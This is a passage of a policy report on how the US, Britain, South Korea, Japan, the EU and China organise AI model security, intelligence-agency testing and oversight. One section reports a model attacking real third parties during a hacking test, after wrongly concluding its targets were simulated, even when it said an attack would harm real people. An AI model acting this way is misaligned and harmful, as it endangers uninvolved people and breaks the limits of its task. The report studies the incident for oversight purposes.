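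Section 710 of S. 4615 would require the NSA director to examine both problems. Within 90 days of enactment, the director would have to report to the intelligence committees on whether the existing process can handle weaknesses in AI, including model theft, poisoned training data and ways to bypass safeguards. If it cannot, and the weaknesses warrant this kind of review, the director would have another 30 days to set up a suitable procedure. The director would also brief the committees on how many ordinary software flaws AI systems are finding, and whether this changes the case for disclosure.

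AI probably strengthens the case for disclosing software flaws. If a rival can find the same flaw with its own model within weeks, keeping it secret becomes much less useful for spying and leaving it open becomes more dangerous. The NSA also gives up less by disclosing one flaw if it can quickly find another. However, software makers may receive reports of more flaws than they can fix, a question also included in Section 710.

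The section's weakness is that the NSA would lead a review of a process in which it has a large stake. The director would have to consult the CIA and the FBI, which also exploit software flaws in their own operations, but not CISA or the Commerce Department. The report would go to the committees, with no requirement to publish any of it. The public does not know how the NSA treats flaws that it uses a developer's unreleased model to find. A company that lends its model for testing might reasonably want to know whether the NSA may use the results for spying.

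### Buyer and examiner

The agencies also buy from the companies whose models they judge. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, contains separate essays by Nguyen and Horowitz on the June memorandum. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that the agencies depend on technology they did not design and cannot easily give up. Under the memorandum, the agencies want contracts that stop suppliers from disabling or changing a model in use without the government's approval.

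An agency that relies on a supplier may be slow to report the supplier's weaknesses. It might also hold back a model made by a company that had refused its contract terms, or want to keep a useful model to itself for longer. No published evidence shows that the NSA has done any of these things, but outsiders could not easily detect them if it had. These incentives may grow, since the House bill would "significantly" increase funding for the agencies' use of frontier models, according to Federal News Network.

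Using a model can also make an agency better at testing it. Analysts who use the model every day may notice failures that a short test misses, and the agency has good reason to want its own tools to be secure. Separating the staff who buy models from those who test them would reduce the conflict of interest without losing the analysts' knowledge.

S. 4615 would give Congress some insight into the agencies as AI customers. Under Section 705, the Director of National Intelligence would report every six months on the new uses of AI that agencies plan for the coming year, along with their risks and tests. Every report would be classified, and the requirement would end in October 2032.

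### What could the agencies learn about users?

People tell chatbots about their health, work, politics and families. Investigating an attack may require access to these conversations, though testing a model does not. A developer that suspects distillation might show the NSA the names, payments and prompts from thousands of accounts. Some of these accounts could belong to Americans who were just heavy users of the service.

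The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what some online services can voluntarily give the government. An exception allows disclosures needed to protect the service's own rights or property, and a developer could invoke it against distillers. Courts have not settled how far the Act applies to conversations with an AI model. Investigators would generally need a warrant to demand the contents of Americans' conversations, but they don't need one if a company can lawfully volunteer them.

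Once the NSA has the data, executive orders and internal rules limit how long it can keep information about Americans and who may see it. Most of these rules also protect permanent residents. The memorandum is less clear about whom it protects. EPIC objects that it refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the law also protects noncitizens in the United States. EPIC also regrets the loss of the framework that accompanied President Biden's memorandum. That framework prohibited some uses of AI and required extra checks on others.

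Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a more powerful tool. It lets the NSA compel American communications companies to help it monitor foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one. The NSA also collects messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners. An AI company whose service counts as a communications service under the law could receive such an order. In June 2026 the House failed to pass a three-week extension the day before the programme was due to expire, according to WNYC's *Trump names Jay Clayton to serve as director of national intelligence*. Surveillance the court has already approved can continue for a time after a lapse.

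The Senate's proposed pilot for sharing intelligence with AI companies would create no new power to collect information on Americans, and the NSA would have to consult a civil liberties official while planning it. But S. 4615 would not require companies to remove customers' names before sharing data with the government. Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* that the Privacy Act of 1974, the main law on federal records about individuals, needs wider coverage and independent oversight now that agencies can obtain so much data.

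### Should an intelligence agency lead?

Nguyen describes how Trump moved more model testing into the security agencies. This has practical advantages, because few civilian bodies can match the NSA's hacking experience, equipment or access to classified systems. The agency also knows which attacks foreign services are trying, so it can judge whether a model would give them something new. A civilian tester without that knowledge might spend weeks testing for a skill that every capable adversary already has.

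However, the NSA can lend much of that expertise. Its staff could design the most sensitive tests and run them for a civilian body, which would receive the models, deal with the developers and publish what it could. Britain's AI testing institute is civilian and works with the country's intelligence agencies. This arrangement would add a step to urgent decisions, and intelligence officers might share less with an outside body than with their own colleagues.

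A civilian agency could publish its methods so researchers can find mistakes in them. It could give a developer written reasons for a decision and let the developer appeal to someone who had not made it. Foreign customers might also trust its findings more. A German bank, for example, may hesitate to buy a model that a foreign spy agency has examined before anyone else, since the agency could have found a weakness and kept it secret.

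Civilian control does not guarantee transparency, a right of appeal or independence. CAISI now publishes less than it did, has no known appeals procedure, and belongs to a department whose head answers to the president. A weak civilian body could make testing look independent to the public while officials elsewhere made the decisions.

Whether an intelligence agency needs to lead depends on how much of the work is secret. Comparing a model with a foreign service's tools requires classified intelligence, but deciding how a company applies for testing, how long a review may take or how to appeal does not. A civilian body should make those decisions, and the NSA should be in charge of the classified tests. Biden set out a similar division of labour in 2024, though his version also lacked an appeal process.

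Five Republicans on the Senate committee, including its chairman, Tom Cotton, gave another reason for caution when they accused agencies under Biden of "mission creep" into domestic affairs, though they were not writing about AI. They want intelligence work to be connected to foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and S. 4615 would add a similar limit to the legal definition of intelligence. Warning a company about Chinese spies easily meets that standard. Asking an American company to delay a release when no foreign state is involved is harder to reconcile with it, though the NSA could answer that such a request belongs to its separate job of securing government systems.

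### Does secrecy concentrate power?

Together, American AI programmes let the same administration see unreleased models first, decide which ones deserve special treatment, help choose who gets early access, grant clearances, award contracts and impose export controls. No single programme gives the executive branch control over AI, and Congress and the courts can check each power if they know how officials use it. But when officials use one power to gain an advantage in another, for example by mentioning a contract while discussing a model's release, the people in the room may be the only ones who know.

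The risk is partly political. An administration could favour developers whose owners support it, or learn of an AI model's powerful new ability months before its opponents do. When Trump chose Bill Pulte to run the intelligence director's office in 2026, WNYC reported that Democrats feared he might use sensitive intelligence against the president's perceived rivals. Early knowledge of a model that excels at hacking or surveillance would raise the same fear.

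Defenders of the programmes can reply that power over AI is already concentrated in a few companies. Without access to unreleased models, officials would have to take those companies' word for what the models can do. That is a good argument for giving the government access, but it does not explain why officials should be able to act on what they learn without telling anyone outside the executive branch. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote the other Council on Foreign Relations essay, thinks the memorandum's language on accountability is sound. But he doubts that people will trust this White House to follow it, because accountability depends on officials who respect outside checks.

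### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Clayton, his "AI czar", in charge of a new group, the Super Intelligence Force. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group has 120 days to report, so its deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

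Clayton now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). The appointment was a reversal for his office. Four months earlier, an unnamed official had said that Trump wanted to wind it down "as much as possible", according to Axios' *Trump picks Jay Clayton for Director of National Intelligence* (2026).

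Choosing someone like Clayton has advantages. A coordinator can settle disputes between agencies, which had fought over who should test models. A source in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) called him "hyper-competent" and a problem-solver. The Senate has confirmed him as intelligence director, and Senate-confirmed officials normally testify to Congress, while White House advisers often refuse. Trump also promised that the group would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies.

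Oversight of the group itself looks weak. The intelligence committees can question Clayton about intelligence, but he could decline to describe advice to the president on economic policy. The intelligence community's inspector general covers the director's official programmes, which may or may not include a White House task force. If all the members are federal officials, the law on open advisory meetings does not apply. The government could also argue that the group's records are not subject to information requests because the group reports to the president. If Clayton called a developer and asked it to delay a model, the developer might not know whether he was acting as head of intelligence or as the president's AI coordinator.

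Section 308 of S. 4615 would deny Clayton's office any police, subpoena or law enforcement powers, as well as any "internal security functions". The director could not use the office to search a developer's premises or to order the developer to hand over documents. Congress placed almost the same limits on the CIA in 1947, when many Americans feared that a central spy agency could become a secret police force. The senators approved Section 308 in May, five months before Trump created the task force, so they did not write it in response to the task force.

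The prohibition would leave most of Clayton's new influence intact. He could still lead meetings, recommend policies and ask companies for favours. He could also work through other task force members who have the powers he lacks. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can demand documents from companies and investigate them for deceptive practices. Its chairman would have to use those powers for the commission's own purposes, but a company that received a friendly request from Clayton would know that the chairman was also on the task force.

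The ban on "internal security functions" is less precise. It could be read to cover protecting American laboratories from foreign spies, although the director's office already coordinates counterintelligence and warns companies. Congress probably does not intend to end that work. It could prevent a dispute by stating that the office may advise developers but may not direct their security, staffing or research.

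### Proposals for better oversight

Nguyen, a former NSA official, wants Congress to write the main rules into the annual defence and intelligence acts rather than leave them to the executive branch alone. The rules would include funding for independent evaluation and a ban on using AI for unlawful domestic surveillance. A later president could not revoke them without Congress.

Christopher Fox, the intelligence community's inspector general, wants law-enforcement powers like those of inspectors general in cabinet departments. The House bill would grant them, with support from Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, and Senator Chuck Grassley. Fox argues that these powers could have preserved evidence and protected whistleblowers during earlier intelligence abuses. They would be most useful when an official had broken the law and less useful against lawful but unwise pressure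 on a company.

Other proposals concern the independence of oversight. James wants the courts to protect privacy board members from being dismissed at will, while Starr (2026), in *Guardrails for Democracy*, wants Congress to strengthen privacy rights and independent oversight. Both approaches would do more for AI oversight if Congress also extended the board's remit beyond terrorism.

S. 4615 would bar the NSA from using the bill's pilot to set standards or requirements for AI development, and would require it to send Congress an unclassified report on the pilot's results and privacy protections. That report would be due only 90 days before the three-year pilot ended, so problems could continue for years before the public learned of them. An annual report would be more useful.

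None of these measures would require an official to record an informal request to a company. Congress could adapt its rules on covert action, which require the president to approve an operation in writing and notify the intelligence committees. Under a similar rule, an official who asked a developer to delay a model or stop a line of research would have to put the request in writing, name any law that made it binding, and send a copy to the committees within seven days. In an emergency, the official could make the request by phone and put it in writing afterwards. Congress could also let developers publish the number of requests they receive each year in broad ranges, as it has allowed for secret surveillance orders since 2015.

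## How do Britain and other democracies divide the work?

In Britain, a civilian institute tests frontier models, and two bodies inside the intelligence agencies advise companies on keeping out hackers and spies. None of the three can make a developer hand over a model or improve its defences. South Korean law gives the country's intelligence service a role in protecting industrial secrets. Japan has begun to grant security clearances to company staff who need government secrets about the economy. The European Union has no spy agency, but it can fine a developer for poor security. Most frontier developers are American, which is a difficulty for all four.

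### The three British bodies

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does the testing. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in early 2025. The minister for AI said in a speech that it has more than a hundred technical experts (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Developers let the institute examine some models before release. These tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). That count comes from the annual report of the institute's own parent department.

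The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handles computer security and is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency and the closest counterpart to the NSA. It publishes advice and helps organisations through serious attacks. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that states had links to about 75 per cent of them. In 2023 the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, led the writing of guidelines on building AI systems securely, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. In 2025 the NCSC also helped draft a government code of practice on AI security, which is voluntary, as are the guidelines.

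The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), founded in 2023 as part of MI5, the domestic security service, advises on personnel and physical security. Its "Think Before You Link" campaign teaches staff to recognise fake professional profiles, such as those of unknown recruiters who send researchers flattering messages. In 2023 MI5 estimated that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. Because start-ups may face both fake recruiters and stolen passwords, the NPSA and the NCSC publish joint advice for them, called Secure Innovation.

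| | UK AISI | NCSC | NPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | A civilian department | GCHQ | MI5 |
| Work on AI | Tests models and studies safeguards | Advises on computer security and responds to attacks | Advises on staff, premises and approaches by spies |
| Access to classified intelligence | Only staff with the right vetting and a need for it | Routine | Routine |
| Power to compel an AI company | None | None | None |
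| Main oversight in Parliament | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Intelligence and Security Committee | Intelligence and Security Committee |

British vetting creates a similar problem to American clearances. Officials normally expect applicants for access to secret material to have lived in Britain for about five years, or about ten for the highest level. UK AISI competes for researchers from all over the world, so some of the people best able to test a model may be unable to read the intelligence about what to test for.

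The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is one way round this. The government announced it in November 2024 with about £8.2 million of initial funding. GCHQ, the NCSC and the defence ministry's research laboratory work there with UK AISI, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. They study how attackers can use AI and manipulate AI systems. An intelligence officer can steer an academic towards studying an attack that matters without explaining how the agency learned of it. The test-bed that American senators have proposed would work in much the same way.

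### What Britain changed in 2026

In May a minister told Parliament that UK AISI had "engaged with" Anthropic before it deployed its Mythos model, according to Westminster Brief. That phrase could describe anything from a meeting to a full test. Washington responded to Mythos by letting the NSA director decide which models are covered, but Britain did not move its model testing into GCHQ.

UK AISI's largest change came in July, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged the science and technology department, which housed the institute, with the business and trade department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The institute's website still named the old department months later. In September the institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, according to Cabinet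 Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her new role gives the institute a direct route to the people who decide policy, though it may also make it harder for the institute to publish findings that embarrass the government.

*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) lists the defensive measures that ministers announced on 12 October. Ministers extended the work of two pilot projects that had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. They also asked the NCSC and UK AISI to plan for an emergency caused by AI agents. Such an emergency might spread faster than the incidents that governments are used to. Most of these measures address harm that AI could do. They protect models from foreign spies only indirectly, by making the networks around them harder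 to enter.

The next day Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside his agency. Constantin (2026), in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*, reports that it draws on experts from UK AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, and that McCallum wants it to "separate the bluster from the realities". MI5 already has similar centres for terrorism and for threats from states. McCallum said the new one would give ministers "a single version of the truth" where departments might otherwise offer competing views.

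Competing views can be useful while the science is unsettled, although ministers need one clear assessment in an emergency. McCallum's examples were terrorists looking for better ways to plan attacks, AI-guided drones and, above all, biological weapons. He did not present the centre mainly as a defence against model theft, although MI5's caseload on hostile states, which its other staff handle, has quadrupled in ten years.

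In December the NCSC went further, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### An accident during a test

Civilian testers also handle dangerous systems. In July 2026, while UK AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by tampering with something they rely on, such as a piece of software.

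Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less markedly.

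The incident supports one argument for having an agency like GCHQ or the NSA run such tests, since these agencies have long experience of keeping dangerous software away from the internet. However, American developers had similar accidents in their own tests, and no public record shows how often intelligence agencies have had them. UK AISI published its investigation within about three months, so other testers can now look for the same failure. They would probably have learned much less from a classified investigation.

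### British laws with real force

Although the three bodies only advise, Parliament has given prosecutors and ministers strong powers that cover some thefts and takeovers.

Section 2 of the National Security Act 2023 created an offence of obtaining or disclosing trade secrets for a foreign power. It carries up to 14 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove three things:

- the information was a trade secret, meaning that specialists in the field did not generally know it, that it had commercial value which exposure would damage, and that one would expect its owner to protect it;
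- the accused took, copied, kept or disclosed it without permission, and knew or should have known that they had no permission;
- the accused acted for a foreign power and knew or should have known it, or intended to benefit one.

The words "should have known" make the British offence easier to prove than American economic espionage. The espionage case against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding failed because prosecutors lacked evidence of his intent. A British prosecutor could instead argue that a reasonable person in the same position would have realised that a foreign government was behind the request. This argument would not help if an engineer stole a method only to start a private company in China.

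The offence covers conduct entirely abroad only if a British person or organisation possessed or controlled the secret. It would cover an employee who copied training code at the London headquarters of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. It would probably not cover a hacker in Asia who took an American company's model weights from a server in California, even if the British government relied on the model.

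The National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires anyone who wants to acquire more than 25 per cent of a company in one of 17 sensitive fields, including AI, to get the government's approval first. A deal completed without approval is legally void, and the buyer can be fined up to 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Ministers can also examine smaller stakes that bring influence over a company, and purchases of technology on its own. The government first used the Act to block a transaction in July 2022, when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing.

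The original rules defined AI rather narrowly. A company had to notify a sale if it worked on AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cybersecurity. A developer of general-purpose models would usually do at least one of these, but a start-up with a new training method might not. Ministers could still call in the start-up's sale if they heard about it. The Act does not cover a buyer who hires the start-up's three best researchers instead of buying the company.

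A third law would come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. The bill would put security duties on large data centres and require them to report serious incidents, with a first notice within 24 hours. It would also let ministers issue binding instructions to regulated organisations on national security grounds. In October ministers were considering whether to add rules on AI incidents and near misses. As drafted, the bill would protect the building where a developer stores its weights, but would not regulate the developer's own laboratory or staff.

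### Should UK AISI be able to insist?

Developers can stop cooperating with UK AISI whenever they like. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute's access to unreleased models relies on the companies' goodwill and has been "under threat". In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The gaps include having no legal right to see a model, no compulsory incident reports and no power to stop a release. The report also considers disagreements between the institute and a company over a model's safety, in which the company's view currently prevails.

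SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says that the government had agreed, in its reply to an earlier committee, to put the institute on a statutory footing. But the government said the aim was to strengthen voluntary collaboration, so it had not promised compulsory access. Narayan has since said that the government will "legislate wherever necessary". By convention, ministers should answer the November report within two months.

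The best reason for leaving UK AISI without powers is that engineers talk more freely to a researcher than to an inspector. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* makes this argument and warns that becoming a regulator would threaten UK AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. The argument concerns which body should hold the power, so Parliament could still let a separate regulator demand access to a model and have UK AISI carry out the tests.

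### Who watches the British agencies?

Parliament divides oversight in the same way as the work, between two committees. The Commons committee that covers business and science can question UK AISI's leaders in public and works mostly from unclassified evidence. The Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of members of both Houses, oversees GCHQ and MI5, including the NCSC and the NPSA. It can see secret material, but ministers can withhold some of it, and the prime minister can have passages removed from its reports before publication. In 2025 its chairman complained publicly that the Cabinet Office, part of the government that the committee is meant to scrutinise, controlled its staff and budget.

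A judge who serves as Investigatory Powers Commissioner checks the agencies' use of intrusive methods such as interception, and a special tribunal hears complaints about them. Neither has much reason to examine security advice to an AI company. Freedom of information law does not apply to GCHQ or MI5. UK AISI's parent department is subject to the law but can refuse to release anything it received from the agencies.

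Neither committee is well placed to oversee the new MI5 centre alone. If a UK AISI expert helps assess a model there, the science committee may not see the result, and the intelligence committee may lack the technical staff to question it. The committees could solve much of this by holding joint closed hearings on the centre's work.

### South Korea: an intelligence service with a legal role

South Korea has spent decades trying to stop rivals from taking the technology of its chip, display and battery makers. The law requires its National Intelligence Service (NIS) to counter foreign spying, explicitly including leaks of industrial and economic information. The NIS has run a centre for protecting industrial secrets since 2003.

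A separate law on industrial technology backs that work with legal duties and penalties. The industry ministry keeps a list of "national core technologies". A company that holds one and suspects a leak must immediately tell the ministry and an intelligence or investigative agency, and can ask them to act. It also needs government approval to export a listed technology developed with public money, and must notify the government before exporting any other listed technology. Someone who illegally sends a core technology abroad faces at least three years in prison. In July 2025 the maximum fine rose to 6.5 billion won (roughly $4.5 million), and prosecutors no longer had to prove that the accused's purpose was for the technology to be used abroad, only that the accused knew it would be.

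Under these rules, the NIS may learn of the kind of theft that an American developer could legally keep secret. But the duty to report depends on the list, which grew out of the country's strengths in manufacturing. A language model's weights get the strictest protection only if officials designate that kind of technology. A leak also can't be reported until someone notices it.

South Korea opened a civilian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, and the country's intelligence service does not lead model testing. Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce risks and report the results to the science ministry.

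South Koreans have particular reason to worry about an intelligence agency with a role in private companies. Officers of the National Intelligence Service (NIS) secretly posted political messages online before the 2012 presidential election, and courts later sent the agency's former director to prison. In 2020 the National Assembly responded by removing the service's power to collect general domestic intelligence and, from 2024, its power to investigate pro-North Korean crimes, but let it keep its industrial role. An assembly committee oversees the service, mostly in closed sessions.

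### Japan: clearances for business

Until recently, Japanese companies outside the defence industry had almost no way to receive government secrets. A 2013 law covered defence, diplomacy, spying and terrorism, and nearly everyone who held a clearance under it was a public official. Japanese businesses complained that foreign partners shut them out of sensitive meetings and joint projects because their staff had no equivalent clearance.

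A second law took effect in May 2025. It covers "important economic security information", meaning government-held information about critical infrastructure and essential supply chains whose disclosure could harm national security. A report on how foreign hackers might disable a data centre could qualify. The process has several steps:

1. The government checks that a company can protect the information and signs a contract with it.
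2. The company names the employees who need access, and each must consent.
3. Officials investigate their links to spying or terrorism, criminal record, past handling of information, drug and alcohol use, mental health and finances.
4. Those who pass can use the information for up to ten years before a new check.

Leaking the information carries up to five years in prison. The law also forbids employers to use the result of a check for any other purpose, so a company should not demote an engineer who fails or declines one. The American offer of help with vetting in NSPM-11 includes no comparable protection.

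The Japanese system protects information the government gives a company, but not the company's own discoveries, so a developer's weights and training methods do not become official secrets. It also does not require any developer to take part. Two review boards in the Diet, Japan's parliament, monitor how ministries use both secrecy laws and can recommend changes but not order them.

Japan leaves testing to a civilian AI safety institute, which it founded in February 2024 within a public agency for information technology. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and lets the government investigate problems and give guidance, but does not provide for fines.

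### The European Union: a duty without a spy agency

The European Union has gone furthest in turning model security into a legal duty. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duty has applied since August 2025 and covers American companies that offer such models in Europe.

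The European Commission, the Union's executive, enforces it through its AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents, test a model itself if those are not enough, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be well before release.

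The word "adequate" leaves much to interpretation. Under a code of practice from July 2025, which offers one way to comply, developers set a security goal that covers non-state outsiders, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". A developer therefore has some freedom to decide whether it expects a foreign intelligence service to attack, and how strong a service to plan for. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

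The Commission has little intelligence of its own with which to challenge that decision. The Union's treaties leave national security solely to each member state. The Union's small intelligence centre in Brussels runs no spies and analyses only what national services choose to send it. If French counterintelligence learned that a foreign service was targeting Mistral, a developer based in Paris, it could warn the company without telling the AI Office. The Commission might then approve security plans that overlooked an attack already in progress. The NSA, by contrast, may know about an attack but cannot require the developer to prepare for it.

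Some EU member states connect the two kinds of work themselves. In 2025, France created a national institute for evaluating AI, whose joint leadership includes the prime minister's defence and security secretariat. The European Parliament, the EU's auditors and the Court of Justice can check the Commission. Each country oversees its own intelligence agencies, and some countries do so much more strictly than others.

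### The designs compared

| | Lead body for protection | Can it compel a developer? | Who tests models? | Main oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSA, with willing companies | Not to improve its security; export controls can restrict a model | NSA for hacking, CAISI for several risks | Congressional intelligence committees and inspectors general |
| Britain | NCSC and NPSA | No; ministers can block investments | UK AISI | Intelligence and Security Committee for the agencies, a Commons committee for UK AISI |
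| South Korea | NIS and the industry ministry | Yes, to report leaks and seek approval for some exports, if the technology is on the list | Developers, with a civilian institute | A committee of the National Assembly |
| Japan | Cabinet Office, for clearances | Only a company that has agreed to receive secrets | A civilian institute | Review boards in the Diet |
| European Union | The Commission's AI Office; national agencies for intelligence | Yes, with fines | Developers, and the AI Office if necessary | European Parliament and Court of Justice; national bodies for intelligence |

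The United States is the only one of the five countries where an intelligence agency formally decides which models need special treatment. This is partly because of where the developers are based. A government that needs a foreign company's permission to see most frontier models has less to gain from a secret threshold.

### What can allies do without American consent?

Allies can study anything already public. UK AISI, for example, can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone. This is a fair substitute for access to unreleased American models, but open models lag behind closed ones. In the institute's tests, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Allies can also buy access to American models once those go on sale, but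 by then hackers can buy access too.

Access to a model before release requires the developer's agreement, and perhaps the US government's. When Narayan confirmed in October that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, the Cabinet Office added that this followed work with developers "and the US Government". This wording does not show that American officials had a veto, but they could impose one, since the export controls of June 2026 also cut off customers in allied countries from two Anthropic models. The unpublished American framework may contain further limits.

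Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share much of their secret intelligence through the Five Eyes partnership. The agency that supplies a report normally controls who else may see it and how it is used. If the NSA told GCHQ that a foreign service had bribed a contractor at Google DeepMind in London, GCHQ would need the NSA's permission before anyone warned the company. If GCHQ had discovered the bribe itself, Britain could decide alone, and MI5 could approach the company that afternoon.

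An ally with good intelligence of its own has more freedom and something to trade with the United States. American developers that want protection have offices, staff and rented data centres in other countries. The local security service there usually knows more than the NSA about who is approaching whom, and American agencies cannot make arrests in London or Seoul.

The Five Eyes partners have cooperated more visibly on advice. Their domestic security chiefs appeared together in California in October 2023 to warn technology companies about Chinese spying, and the five countries have since issued shared versions of Britain's Secure Innovation guidance. Cyber agencies from the other four countries also co-signed the AI Security Center's first guidance in 2024. Japan and South Korea are outside the partnership and exchange secrets under separate agreements. Japan's new security clearances should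 make its agreements easier to use with companies.

In June 2024, Canada's Parliament changed the law to let the country's intelligence service share more specific information with companies, universities and others to help them resist threats, subject to limits on Canadians' personal data. Previously, the service could give little more than general briefings to anyone outside the federal government. Unlike the US Senate's proposed pilot, the Canadian law does not require recipients to be military or intelligence suppliers.

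Allies also hold valuable parts of the AI supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make much of the fast memory that AI chips need. A state trying to catch up in AI would have good reason to spy on these companies, and the Dutch and South Korean governments can protect them without American help. NSPM-11 orders a strategy for working with allies, which suggests that Washington recognises its dependence on them, though the order concerns foreign AI threats in general.

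Governments can also influence developers by controlling access to customers. The European Union can make security a condition of selling to about 450 million people, without the American government's agreement. Britain could do the same for its smaller market, but developers might then release models there later or not at all. The Commons committee acknowledges that most developers of the leading models are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction.

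Burnham hopes to achieve more through diplomacy. Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that he wants the country "in the driving seat" on AI regulation. The committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its year as chair to secure a global convention on AI safety and security. A convention could set common rules for protecting models and reporting thefts, but it would bind American developers only if the United States joined.

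## How does China protect its own AI?

Like the United States, China guards its AI against foreign spies, but it also restricts what its own companies and engineers may sell or take abroad. In 2026 the government cancelled an American company's purchase of a start-up with Chinese founders, created a new kind of travel ban for people who break technology-export rules, and proposed export controls on the largest AI models. Private companies build most of China's leading models, but Chinese law gives them much less freedom to refuse a security agency than American developers have.

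### The Ministry of State Security

The Ministry of State Security spies abroad and hunts foreign spies at home, work that the United States divides mainly between the CIA and the FBI. It answers to the Communist Party's top political and legal body, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Since 2023 it has addressed the public through an account on WeChat, China's main messaging service.

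In September 2026 the minister, Chen Yixin, wrote about AI in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. The first of his six risks was political: "hostile forces" could use AI to spread rumours cheaply and on a large scale. He also named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not claim that anyone had used them against China. In the translation in Cowhig (2026), *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". Security in this sense includes protecting Party rule, so it covers controlling a model's output as well as preventing its theft.

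In June the ministry warned developers that grey-market services that relay requests to foreign AI models could expose users' data, citing leaks and backdoors (Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). American agencies accuse Chinese companies of using such services to copy American models. The Cyberspace Administration was reportedly also checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed their users' questions to Claude. That claim comes from a Gizmodo story relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, not from an official statement.

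### Duties in published law

Four sets of published rules matter most to an AI developer.

| Rules | Main duties | Possible effect on a developer |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | Support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and keep it secret | An officer could ask for technical help or access to records |
| Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023) | Guard against spying and give investigators truthful evidence | If officials designate the company a key organisation, it must train its staff and monitor some who leave |
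| Data Security Law (2021) | Protect "important" data, help security agencies that follow approval procedures, and get permission before giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police | Some training data could need special protection |
| Technology export rules | Get a licence to export restricted technology; do not export prohibited technology | A company might need permission to transfer a training method to a foreign partner |

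The 2023 revision widened the definition of espionage, which had centred on state secrets and intelligence, to also cover other documents and data "related to national security and interests". An unpublished training method could fit that description even if nobody had classified it. The ministry can also stop citizens from leaving China for a set period if it thinks they might harm national security or cause a major loss to national interests once abroad. It does not have to show that they have broken a rule.

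China's National Intelligence Law creates a duty to help with intelligence work, with few stated limits. Foreign governments often cite it as proof that any Chinese company must spy on request. Chinese officials reply that the law also protects the rights of individuals and organisations, and that China does not ask companies to break other countries' laws. How often intelligence officers have used the law with AI developers is not public.

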